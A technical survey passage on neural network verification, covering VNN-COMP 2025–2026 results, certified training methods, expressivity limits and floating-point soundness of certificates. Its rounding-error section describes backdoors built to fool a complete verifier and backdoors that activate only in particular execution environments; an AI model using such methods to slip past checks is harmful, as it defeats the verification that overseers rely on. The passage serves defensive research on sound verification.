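| ViT | vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 62.5% | 41.5% |
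| cGAN | image generator and evaluator | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| VGG16 | convolutional | 138 million | 150,528 | 100% | 77.8% |

A problem counts as solved if the verifier either proves robustness or finds a counterexample. On the CORA benchmark, 131 of the 153 problems that α,β-CROWN solved had counterexamples. On a benchmark of traffic-sign networks with binary weights, it found counterexamples for 43 of 45 problems and proved robustness for none. The shares of problems solved on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are also not verified accuracies, because the organisers had removed images that plain CROWN could certify.

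One benchmark encodes random 3-SAT formulas as ReLU networks, much as the NP-hardness proof in the first section does. Three tools solved all 100 formulas, which had up to 100 variables. Random formulas of this size are evidently much easier than the worst case.

### Transformers and large vision models

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The cGAN networks have up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs vary, each within a small range. VGG16, the largest network in the competition, classifies full-sized ImageNet photographs. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 VGG16 problems, proving 17 and finding a counterexample for the other. But in some of these problems only a single pixel may change, so the result doesn't mean that the tool can generally certify VGG16 against changes to every pixel.

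Transformers are harder to verify for their size because they contain softmax functions and products of variables, which are curved. Splitting a curved function leaves smaller curved pieces, so each split reduces the relaxation error without removing it, and no fixed number of splits makes the network linear. GenBaB, which is part of α,β-CROWN, extends branch and bound to such functions.

The competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers and three attention heads. They use batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation, which is linear after training and so easier to verify. The networks classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. At ℓ∞ radius 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved 125 of 200 properties within 100 seconds each. These are difficult cases, because the benchmark leaves out images that a simple CROWN-like method can verify or an attack can break. However, the networks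 have fewer than 80,000 parameters, while ordinary vision transformers have tens of millions.

For language, the competition covers even less of the system. The safeNLP networks classify sentences, for example by whether they ask if the user is talking to a machine. A large pretrained model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which a small classifier with 128 hidden neurons then labels. The proof covers only the classifier. The verifier proves that the classifier gives the same answer for every list in a box, but the proof doesn't cover a rephrased sentence that the pretrained model maps outside the box.

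### The 2026 competition

The 2026 competition, held in Lisbon in July, had 24 regular and six extended benchmarks with 3,618 problems in total. α,β-CROWN won again, and a new verifier, vibecheck, came second. Its developers at Stony Brook University had the coding agent Claude Code write it over two months. The verifier combines known techniques, including zonotopes, optimised slopes and mixed-integer programs, with a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver. PyRAT came third and NeuralSAT fourth.

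One of the 13 ranked tools, SuperSimple, is a deliberately simple baseline that runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never splits. It finished ninth, ahead of four tools that do more, although all four entered fewer benchmarks. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, SuperSimple is meant partly to show which benchmarks have become too easy.

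A new benchmark focuses on networks that are still hard to certify even though their training made this easier. α,β-CROWN ran on 10,000 test images for each of six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems. The table shows the four CIFAR-10 networks.

| Network | ε (ℓ∞) | Accuracy | Verified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
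| Wide CNN-7 | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CNN-7 | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

At 2/255, the wide network has lower verified accuracy than the narrower one, but this may be because the verifier timed out on some images. If all of those images were robust, the wide network's true robust accuracy would be 74.61%, compared with 72.62% for the narrower network. The experiment therefore can't determine which network is more robust, even though the timeouts on the wide network alone used more than 16 days of computing time.

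## Training networks that are easy to certify

A verifier can certify far more images for one network than for another of the same size. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained one seven-layer convolutional architecture on CIFAR-10 in two ways. The first network learned from PGD attacks. At ℓ∞ radius 2/255, its accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, was 73.3%, but a branch-and-bound verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. The second network, trained with a method described below, had a slightly lower accuracy under attack, 70.7%, but the verifier certified 64.4%.

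Layer bounds explain much of the difference. In *Certified Training*, Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) used intervals to bound the neurons of several CIFAR-10 networks at the same radius. On average, 65.5% of the ReLUs were unstable in a network trained on PGD attacks, compared with 1.2% in one trained to have good interval bounds. Some of the 65.5% are unstable only because intervals are loose.

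### Training on the worst margin the relaxation allows

Suppose the input x2 has an adjustable weight s in the small network, so that h1 = x1 + s·x2 and h2 = x1 − s·x2. The original network has s = 1. For any s between 0 and 1, the maximum of a1 + a2 is 2, so the true margin is 1 on the whole ball. But intervals give h3 ≤ 2s − 0.5, so the proven margin is −0.5 for s = 1, 0.5 for s = 0.5, and the exact value of 1 once s is at most 0.25. Lowering s can reduce a loss computed from the interval bound, but it doesn't change the ordinary training loss at the nominal input, because h1 and h2 are both 0 there for any s.

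Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which can be written in terms of the margins mⱼ between the correct class and each rival j. It falls when any margin rises. If Lⱼ is a proved lower bound on mⱼ, then at every input x in the ball

ln(1 + Σ exp(−mⱼ(x))) ≤ ln(1 + Σ exp(−Lⱼ)).

The right-hand side is the certified loss. It is an upper bound on the worst loss in the ball, and may exceed that loss even if every Lⱼ is exact, because different rivals may do best at different inputs. If the certified loss is below ln 2, about 0.69, then every Lⱼ is positive and the network is certified at that input. For the original small network, the certified loss is 0.97 with intervals and 0.47 with back-substitution, while the true worst loss is 0.31. Training software can differentiate the certified loss with respect to the weights and lower it like any other loss.

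Wong and Kolter trained networks to be easier to certify in 2018, using their parallel-line bounds. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, an ordinary network had a test error of 1.07%, but PGD raised this to 81.68% and the verifier certified nothing. After certified training, the same architecture had a test error of 1.80%, an error of 4.11% under PGD and a certified error of at most 5.82% (given in the abstract as "less than 5.8%"). The training therefore made the network more robust as well as easier to verify. It took about five hours, between 100 and 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. On Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing images, certified training raised the test error much more, from 9.4% to 21.7%.

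### Why looser bounds trained better networks

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that tighter relaxations gave worse training results, even though they give better certificates for a finished network. They trained networks with five relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. The table shows verified accuracy for convolutional networks on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The tightness score measures how much each relaxation certifies on an ordinary MNIST network over a range of radii. hBox treats linear layers exactly but replaces each unstable ReLU with an interval.

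| Relaxation | Tightness | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Continuous | Low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% | yes | yes |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% | no | yes |
| Interval layer bounds, CROWN at the end | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% | no | no |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% | yes | no |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory | no | no |

Intervals gave the best result in five of six combinations of dataset and architecture and came within a percentage point of the best in the sixth.

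The worse results from tighter relaxations must come from the search for good weights, not from tightness itself. hBox, for example, is never looser than intervals on any network, so it would certify at least as many images on the best network that interval training could possibly find. Jovanović and colleagues propose two reasons why the search is harder.

First, the loss can jump. For example, the network 1 + ReLU(x + w) has one input x in [−1, 1] and one trainable weight w. For w just below 0, CROWN uses the lower line with slope 0, which gives a lower bound of 1. For w just above 0, it uses slope 1, and the bound drops to w. At w = 0.1, the gradient of the bound points towards larger w, although lowering w just past 0 would raise the bound to 1. hBox bounds have similar jumps where a neuron becomes stable, but interval and DeepZ bounds are continuous.

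The second reason is sensitivity, or how complicated the bounds become as functions of the weights. When the first layer's weights shift by δ in a fixed direction, interval bounds change piecewise linearly. DeepZ and CROWN use the slope u/(u − l), a ratio of two expressions in δ, and each later layer adds and multiplies many such ratios. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the result can be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000. Such a function can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. The degree is only an upper limit, but Jovanović and colleagues also measured high sensitivity for DeepZ early in training.

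Comparing the five relaxations cannot separate these causes, because the relaxations differ in several ways at once. The researchers came closer to doing so in a further experiment, where they widened the interval bounds before each ReLU by an amount that jumped more or less often as the weights changed. At one level of widening, verified accuracy on MNIST fell from 81.8% with the fewest jumps to 57.0% with the most, although the bounds were about equally tight. A continuous version with looser bounds reached 80.0%, so a few jumps did less harm than the extra looseness. The researchers also tried to fix the tighter relaxations, but improving one property often made another worse, and no variant outperformed plain intervals.

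### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and local optima are the obstacle, averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights should help, because the average is continuous and has shallower local optima. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) tested this on small convolutional networks in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*. Their first method estimates the gradient using only the loss values at pairs of opposite random changes. The table gives verified accuracy in percent, with the same complete verifier used for all results.

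| Dataset, ε | Intervals, ordinary gradients | DeepPoly, ordinary gradients | Intervals, smoothed | DeepPoly, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23 | 90.04 | 87.02 | 91.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23 | 66.69 | 74.00 | 74.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69 | 36.72 | 34.09 | 38.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72 | 22.97 | 21.75 | 22.19 |

With smoothing, DeepPoly beat intervals in every row, which supports the explanation. But smoothed DeepPoly beat ordinary interval training only at the two smaller radii. Smoothing made interval training worse throughout, probably because 256 random samples give a crude estimate of the gradient.

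The second method averages ordinary gradients at two randomly changed copies of the network and is up to 40 times faster. With DeepPoly, it reached a verified accuracy of 59.3% on a CIFAR-10 network with 1.25 million parameters at radius 2/255. MTL-IBP, an interval-based method described below, reached 56.4% on the same architecture. DeepPoly is still too slow to train the record-holding seven-layer networks, which have about 17 million parameters, so their training still relies on intervals.

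### Mixing attacks with interval bounds

Interval training has its own drawback. Lowering the weight s improves the interval bound without making the small network more robust, and it suppresses x2, which the network might need to classify other inputs. According to *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023), interval training at large radii makes the interval bounds almost exact, although robustness generally doesn't require this.

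SABR (Müller et al.) reduces this pressure by propagating a smaller box. It runs a PGD attack and places a box of radius λε around the result, shifting the box if necessary to keep it inside the original ball. It then computes the interval loss on that box alone. In the small network with s = 1 and λ = 0.2, intervals give h3 ≤ −0.1 wherever the small box lies, so the training loss equals the true worst-case loss and no longer pushes s down.

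A low loss on the small box does not guarantee anything about the rest of the ball. This is acceptable because a sound verifier checks the finished network, but that verifier must be strong. With λ = 1, which is ordinary interval training, plain intervals certified almost as many images as branch and bound. As λ decreased, the number certified by intervals fell quickly, while the number certified by branch and bound rose at first, because the networks became more accurate, and then fell. In SABR's CIFAR-10 network, 3.7% of the ReLUs were unstable, about three times as many as in the interval-trained network, but its ordinary accuracy was much higher.

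SABR is one example of an expressive loss. As De Palma defines it, such a loss has a parameter α that moves it continuously upwards, from the loss at an adversarial example for α = 0 to the certified loss for α = 1. MTL-IBP simply takes the weighted average

(1 − α) · attack loss + α · interval loss.

CC-IBP averages the margins from attacks and interval bounds before computing the loss. TAPS instead trains with interval bounds for the first part of the network and attacks for the rest.

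Two methods from 2026 also use a teacher, a network of the same architecture trained only on attacks. De Palma's CC-Dist extends CC-IBP by pulling the network's activations before the last layer towards the teacher's. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, which replaces the attack loss in MTL-IBP with one that trains the network to give attacked images the class probabilities that the teacher gives clean ones. These probabilities set a finite target for each margin, whereas the usual attack loss keeps falling as the margins grow.

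The table, from Melis and colleagues, gives ordinary accuracy followed by verified accuracy, in percent. TinyImageNet has small photographs from 200 classes. The TAPS row shows the better of two variants.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | 67.49, 55.99 | 48.51, 35.28 | 26.77, 19.82 |
| SABR | 77.86, 63.61 | 52.71, 35.34 | 30.58, 20.96 |
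| TAPS | 77.05, 64.21 | 49.96, 35.25 | 30.63, 22.31 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82, 64.41 | 54.28, 35.41 | 35.97, 27.73 |
| CC-Dist | 81.55, 64.60 | 55.13, 35.52 | 43.78, 27.88 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21, 65.08 | 53.69, 35.84 | 40.06, 28.19 |
| SortNet | 67.72, 56.94 | 54.84, 40.39 | 25.69, 18.18 |
| AD-CERT's teacher | 88.67, about 0 | 73.55, about 0 | 46.78, about 0 |

The mixed methods clearly improve on intervals at the two smaller radii. At 8/255, they have raised ordinary accuracy by several points but barely changed the verified accuracy of ReLU networks. AD-CERT's lead over CC-Dist is 0.32 points, and it was only 0.08 in a second run with the same settings. SortNet, which is not a ReLU network, does much better at this radius. Its architecture limits how fast the outputs can change under the ℓ∞ norm. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limitation at such radii.

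The entry for MTL-IBP at 2/255 is uncertain. Balauca and colleagues report a verified accuracy of 63.24% and an accuracy under attack of 64.41%, and De Palma's own runs averaged 63.21%.

The AD-CERT networks have lower ordinary accuracy than their teachers, by 9.5 and 19.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.7 points on TinyImageNet. Their accuracy under AutoAttack is only 2 to 5 points lower. The teachers' verified accuracy of "about 0" means only that the verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. De Palma's teacher for TinyImageNet reached 17.4% verified accuracy on 500 images. On ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, CC-Dist reached 28.6% accuracy and 14.1% verified accuracy at radius 1/255, while its teacher had 40.3% accuracy.

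### Which functions allow exact bounds

Some of the lost accuracy might be unavoidable if the networks that a relaxation bounds tightly can represent only certain functions. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) examines which continuous, piecewise linear functions can be represented by a ReLU network whose computed bounds equal the true range on every input box.

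For a function of one variable that never decreases or never increases, interval bounds can be exact. A network can build such a function by adding steps that rise from 0 to a height β and then stay level. Each step needs two ReLUs in sequence, one to cut off values below 0 and one to cut off values above β. All the steps reach their extremes at the same ends of the input interval, so adding their ranges gives the exact range of the sum.

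An earlier proof showed that no ReLU network that computes |x| has exact interval bounds on every input interval. For example, interval bounds give ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) the range [0, 2] on [−1, 1], but the true range is [0, 1]. The triangle relaxation gives the exact range here, and Baader and colleagues prove that it can do so for every convex function of one variable. Relaxing a whole layer jointly can give exact ranges for all piecewise linear functions of one variable.

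With two variables, even max(x, y) has no finite ReLU network with exact triangle bounds on every box. The proof uses a neighbourhood of a point on the line x = y, small enough that each ReLU either stays in one state or switches exactly on that line. There, one can replace the network by a linear function plus a multiple of ReLU(x − y) without loosening the triangle bounds. The only such formula for the maximum is y + ReLU(x − y), whose upper bound on the unit square is 1.5 instead of 1, as computed earlier.

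This result is less restrictive in practice than it sounds, because a certificate needs a positive bound on particular balls, not exact bounds on every box. Baader and colleagues also cite an earlier theorem that, for any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, some ReLU network has interval bounds within that tolerance on every box. Such a network may be huge, and training may never produce it. The results for one variable do suggest that tighter relaxations make more networks available to training, if the optimisation problems can be overcome.

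### Replacing ReLUs by linear functions

Linearity grafting removes unstable neurons by replacing selected ReLUs with functions γh + ω, where γ and ω are trainable. Because these functions are linear, they need no relaxation. The original 2022 method chose neurons that were often unstable but seemed unimportant. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, instead favour unstable neurons with wide layer bounds and large outgoing weights, because these loosen the next layer's bounds the most. They start from an adversarially trained network, replace the chosen ReLUs and continue adversarial training.

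The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255, in percent. Verified accuracy is measured on the first 1,000 test images, with a limit of 300 seconds per image.

| Network | Method | Accuracy | Under PGD | Verified | Unstable neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-B | no grafting | 80.13 | 63.00 | 36.7 | 16.74 |
| CNN-B | original grafting | 73.49 | 57.40 | 48.1 | 5.44 |
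| CNN-B | Han and Kim | 73.16 | 57.17 | 51.6 | 5.08 |
| ConvBig | no grafting | 86.76 | 73.98 | 1.5 | 17.75 |
| ConvBig | original grafting | 77.73 | 61.52 | 35.3 | 5.99 |
| ConvBig | Han and Kim | 74.31 | 58.33 | 46.2 | 5.57 |
| ConvHuge | no grafting | 89.56 | 74.06 | 0.2 | 17.32 |
| ConvHuge | original grafting | 78.65 | 62.17 | 9.4 | 9.21 |
| ConvHuge | Han and Kim | 79.62 | 62.62 | 32.3 | 8.80 |

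With Han and Kim's choice of neurons, the verifier certified more images on all three networks, although the share of unstable neurons was only slightly lower than with the original method. The grafted networks were less robust to PGD attacks than the ungrafted ones, so the gain came from easier verification.

Han and Kim attribute the gain to a smaller Lipschitz constant within the ball. They state a lemma that grafting with a slope γ of at most 1 never increases this constant, but this isn't true of every network. If two identical ReLUs cancel in the output, replacing only one of them makes their combined contribution vary with the input, where before it was zero. The lemma does hold for the usual upper bounds on the constant, which let the slope of each unstable ReLU take any value from 0 to 1, provided γ is also in that range.

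Certified training still gives better certificates but takes longer. On CNN-B, MTL-IBP reached a verified accuracy of 57.0% after 183 minutes, while Han and Kim report 39 minutes for their method. The MTL-IBP network had more unstable neurons, 7.4% compared with 5.1%. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, Han and Kim added a loss term that pushes neurons towards stability. This cut the unstable share to 0.25%, but verified accuracy was only 81.8%. A version of the original grafting method that left 5% of neurons unstable reached 95.3%. Accuracy under PGD fell to 86.7% with the added loss term, so the network was easier to analyse but less robust.

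## Rounding error and the validity of certificates

The proofs in the previous sections assume exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers in floating point, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round the result of each operation. The common formats float64, float32 and float16 hold about 16, 7 and 3 decimal digits. Rounding can invalidate a certificate by making the verifier compute a lower bound slightly above the true minimum, or by making the deployed network compute a slightly different function from the one in the proof.

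### Errors in the verifier's own arithmetic

Suppose a verifier keeps only three significant digits when it certifies the small network. The upper line for the third neuron is (h3 + 2.5)/6, which becomes 0.167h3 + 0.417 when its coefficients are rounded to nearest. At h3 = −2.5 the rounded line is −0.0005, but the ReLU's output is 0. The rounded line is therefore not an upper bound, and the proof is invalid even though its conclusion is true.

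Real verifiers use float32 or float64, so each rounding error is far smaller, but they perform millions of operations. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) notes that Reluplex and MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, had already sometimes given wrong results on large benchmarks. Most current tools still ignore the problem. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Marabou, CORA, nnenum and NNV among the verifiers that assume exact arithmetic both for the network and for their own calculations.

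### Differences between the verified and the deployed network

The result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 when added from left to right, but 101 when the two small numbers are added first. Software libraries and processors order long sums differently, so the same weights can define many slightly different functions.

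Jia and Rinard compared five implementations of convolution in PyTorch and found that their first-layer outputs usually differed. When they changed a single pixel by up to a millionth, the network's outputs fluctuated irregularly even though no ReLU switched on or off, so the fluctuations came from rounding alone.

To test whether such differences can invalidate a certificate, Jia and Rinard took 32 certified images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and adjusted the brightness until MIPVerify could only just certify them. In 82 of 320 combinations of image and implementation, they found an input inside the certified ball that the network classified differently. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the adjusted ones. Its looser bounds therefore prevented false certificates in this test, but CROWN did issue false certificates for a network whose weights Jia and Rinard had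 chosen themselves.

The error can be much larger if an attacker designs the network. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, added a backdoor to an MNIST network so that a small change to any image would change the network's prediction. MIPVerify reported that 4.38% of the test images were misclassified or vulnerable, the same as for the original network, when the correct figure was 100%.

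One defence against this particular attack is to change each weight at random by up to one part in a billion, which did not change the network's accuracy. The backdoor stops working in about half of the copies altered this way. In one copy where it still worked, MIPVerify detected it for 98.3% of the images.

Murray tested a certifier that calculates with exact fractions, so it has no rounding errors of its own. A computer-checked proof shows that its method is correct. It certifies an input if the margin there exceeds ε times the margin's Lipschitz constant. For three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at ℓ2 radii of about two millionths or less. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates.

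Murray then altered the networks' weights to amplify rounding errors. The MNIST network's accuracy barely changed, from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but the search found counterexamples to 24 of these certificates. On the altered CIFAR-10 network, it found counterexamples to 370 certificates, or 7.9%. These counts are lower limits because the search can miss counterexamples.

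For a normally trained network in float32, rounding seems unlikely to matter unless the proven margin is close to zero, but it is a serious concern when the network comes from an untrusted supplier. Murray also describes backdoors that activate only in a particular execution environment, such as one with a different precision or order of summation. A verifier that analyses only the network in exact arithmetic cannot detect these backdoors, however carefully it handles its own rounding.

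### Rounding outwards

A verifier can guard against rounding error in its own calculations by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the three-digit example, it could keep the slope 0.167 and raise the constant to 0.418, which puts the line above the ReLU everywhere on [−2.5, 0.5]. The bound on f then falls from 0.5 to 0.498.

DeepZ, DeepPoly and GPUPoly round in this way and also add error terms for the network's own operations. PyRAT also uses rounded interval arithmetic. The extra computation is moderate, and the short running times given earlier for GPUPoly already include it. The loss of certificates can be much more serious, as the comparison below shows.

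Outward rounding can also make a mixed-integer verifier sound, but Jia and Rinard point out that the layer bounds must be calculated with outward rounding too. Using exact fractions would avoid rounding, but Jia and Rinard doubt that an exact solver would be fast enough.

### An allowance for the network's rounding

Instead of tracking the network's rounding through every step of the proof, a verifier can bound its total effect on the margin. Suppose a neuron adds n products wᵢzᵢ. Whatever the order of the additions, the computed sum differs from the exact one by at most

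((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) · Σ|wᵢzᵢ|,

apart from a tiny term for numbers too close to zero to store accurately. Here u is the largest relative error of one operation, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for float32. With 784 inputs, the factor in front of the sum is about 0.00005. With 3,072 inputs in float16 it is about 3.5, so the possible error is larger than the sum of the absolute terms and the bound is useless.

Murray carries this error forward through the layers. Each weight matrix multiplies the incoming error by at most slightly more than its spectral norm, and each layer adds new rounding error proportional to the size of its inputs. The method also checks that no number becomes too large for the format. The result is a limit E on the margin's error over the whole ball. If a valid lower bound on the exact margin is greater than E, the deployed network is proved robust.

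Murray's own certifier starts from the margin m that the deployed network computes at the nominal input, and requires

m − Kε − (E₀ + E) > 0,

where K is the Lipschitz constant and E₀ limits the rounding error at the nominal input. The condition needs two error terms because K applies only to the exact network. The proof must pass from the computed margin to the exact one, across the ball, and back to the computed margin at the other input.

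The table gives verified accuracy in percent for float32 networks. "Measured" means Murray also ran each network in float64 and used the results to tighten the error limits. For GPUPoly, "partial" is a lenient setting that leaves out some of the float32 rounding, and "full" is its own float32 mode. EMNIST contains handwritten characters, here in 62 or 47 classes.

| Network | Murray, exact | Murray, worst case | Murray, measured | GPUPoly, exact | GPUPoly, partial | GPUPoly, full |
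|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 | 90.46 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

GPUPoly adds an error term for every product, and these terms accumulate through the width and depth of a network. Murray's method subtracts a single number from the margin to allow for rounding error. The networks tested suit Murray's method because their training limited their Lipschitz constants, but GPUPoly had the easier task, since it only had to certify an ℓ∞ box inside each ℓ2 ball.

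Rounding error grows with the norm of the input vector, which was 207 times ε for CIFAR-10 and 35 times ε for EMNIST. Network size does not explain Murray's large loss on CIFAR-10, because the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and lost less than one point.

In float64, neither method lost any certificates. In float16, neither certified anything. This is a serious limitation for networks deployed at low precision.

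A bound that covers every order of summation doesn't cover every implementation, because some use a different formula. The Winograd algorithm, for example, computes convolutions by a formula with larger errors, and it accounted for 32 of Jia and Rinard's 82 counterexamples. They recommend that developers of sound verifiers state which implementations their proofs cover. They also warn against informal allowances, such as verifying at ε = 0.1 and claiming robustness at 0.09999, because nothing ensures that the error is smaller than the allowance.

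Another way to eliminate the rounding error is to restrict all weights and activations to multiples of sufficiently large fixed steps and round each result to the nearest permitted value. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) examines a different approach, applying general software verifiers to the network's program code. According to Murray, the networks in the paper's benchmark have at most 170,000 parameters, and the verifiers solved few of the problems.

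### Proofs that a separate program checks

A mature verifier is a large program, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) notes that proving all of it correct would be close to infeasible. Instead, the verifier can record the steps of its proof so that a much smaller program can check them.

For a verifier that splits neurons, the record is a tree of cases. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the proof for each final case as a list of multipliers that combines the case's linear constraints into an obvious contradiction. For example, in the small network with margin 0.4 − a3, one case is h1 ≥ 0 and h2 ≥ 0. A violation there requires h3 ≥ 0, where h3 = 2x1 − 2.5. Adding twice the constraint x1 ≤ 1 gives the contradiction 0 ≤ −0.5. The checker needs only the multipliers, not the search that found them. It must also confirm that the splits cover all cases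 and that every additional bound in the record follows from an allowed rule.

Rounding in the solver cannot make the checker accept an invalid certificate if the checker uses exact fractions. Any non-negative multipliers for the inequalities are allowed, so the checker can take the solver's slightly inaccurate ones and test whether they still produce a contradiction. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time for one check grows linearly with the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions. The total time can still be large because branch and bound may produce hundreds of thousands of cases.

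If a check fails, the user gets a warning instead of a false certificate. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) proposes passing the failed case to a slower SMT solver with sound arithmetic.

Marabou can produce such proofs, but its built-in checker also uses floating point, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). Researchers have since built a checker with its own correctness proof. For bound propagation, *TorchLean* (2026) provides a checker, written in the proof assistant Lean, that recomputes interval and CROWN bounds and accepts a certificate only if they match.

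A checked proof removes the need to trust the verifier's arithmetic. But if the proof's constraints describe the network in exact arithmetic, the proof doesn't cover rounding errors in the deployed network.

### Wrong answers in competitions

At VNN-COMP 2025, one wrong answer lost a tool as many points as 15 correct ones earned. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, and the organisers run that input through a standard program, ONNX Runtime. They ignore any outputs the tool reports.

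This procedure easily exposes a false counterexample, but it exposes a false "robust" verdict only if another tool finds a real counterexample. That is unlikely on some benchmarks, such as the vision transformer benchmark, which leaves out most images on which a PGD attack succeeds. Its designers acknowledge in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that it may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers.

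An answer can also earn points without being a proof. SobolBox reports "robust" when sampling and local optimisation find no violation, and its description calls this result "high-confidence but unsound". Under the rules, this answer earned as many points as a proof unless another tool produced a counterexample.

*Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024) addresses this weakness with SoundnessBench, a benchmark of networks that contain deliberately hidden counterexamples, so that a "robust" answer is known to be wrong. The 2025 competition included SoundnessBench in its regular track.

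VNN-COMP changed its treatment of rounding in 2026. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints slightly, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Under the new rules, a counterexample's input must satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output misses its constraints by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but its counterexample cannot count against a tool that reported "robust". *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* states that the verdict on borderline cases still depends on the reference software, so the organisers fixed its version.

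### One input, one norm and one radius

Even a certificate that accounts for all rounding covers only the ball around one input. A verified accuracy of 63.5% on 200 test images has a margin of error of about seven percentage points as an estimate for new images from the same source. It may not apply to images from another source. One can run the verifier on each new image, but without the correct label this can prove only that the prediction is stable within the ball around that image.

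A certificate in one norm gives only a weak guarantee in another. An ℓ2 certificate of radius 0.3 for a 784-pixel image lets all pixels change at once by only 0.3/28, or about 0.011, which is less than three of the 255 brightness steps. An ℓ∞ certificate of radius 0.1 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.1, although the corners of the ℓ∞ ball are much further from its centre.

Nor does a certificate at radius ε rule out an adversarial example just outside the ball.
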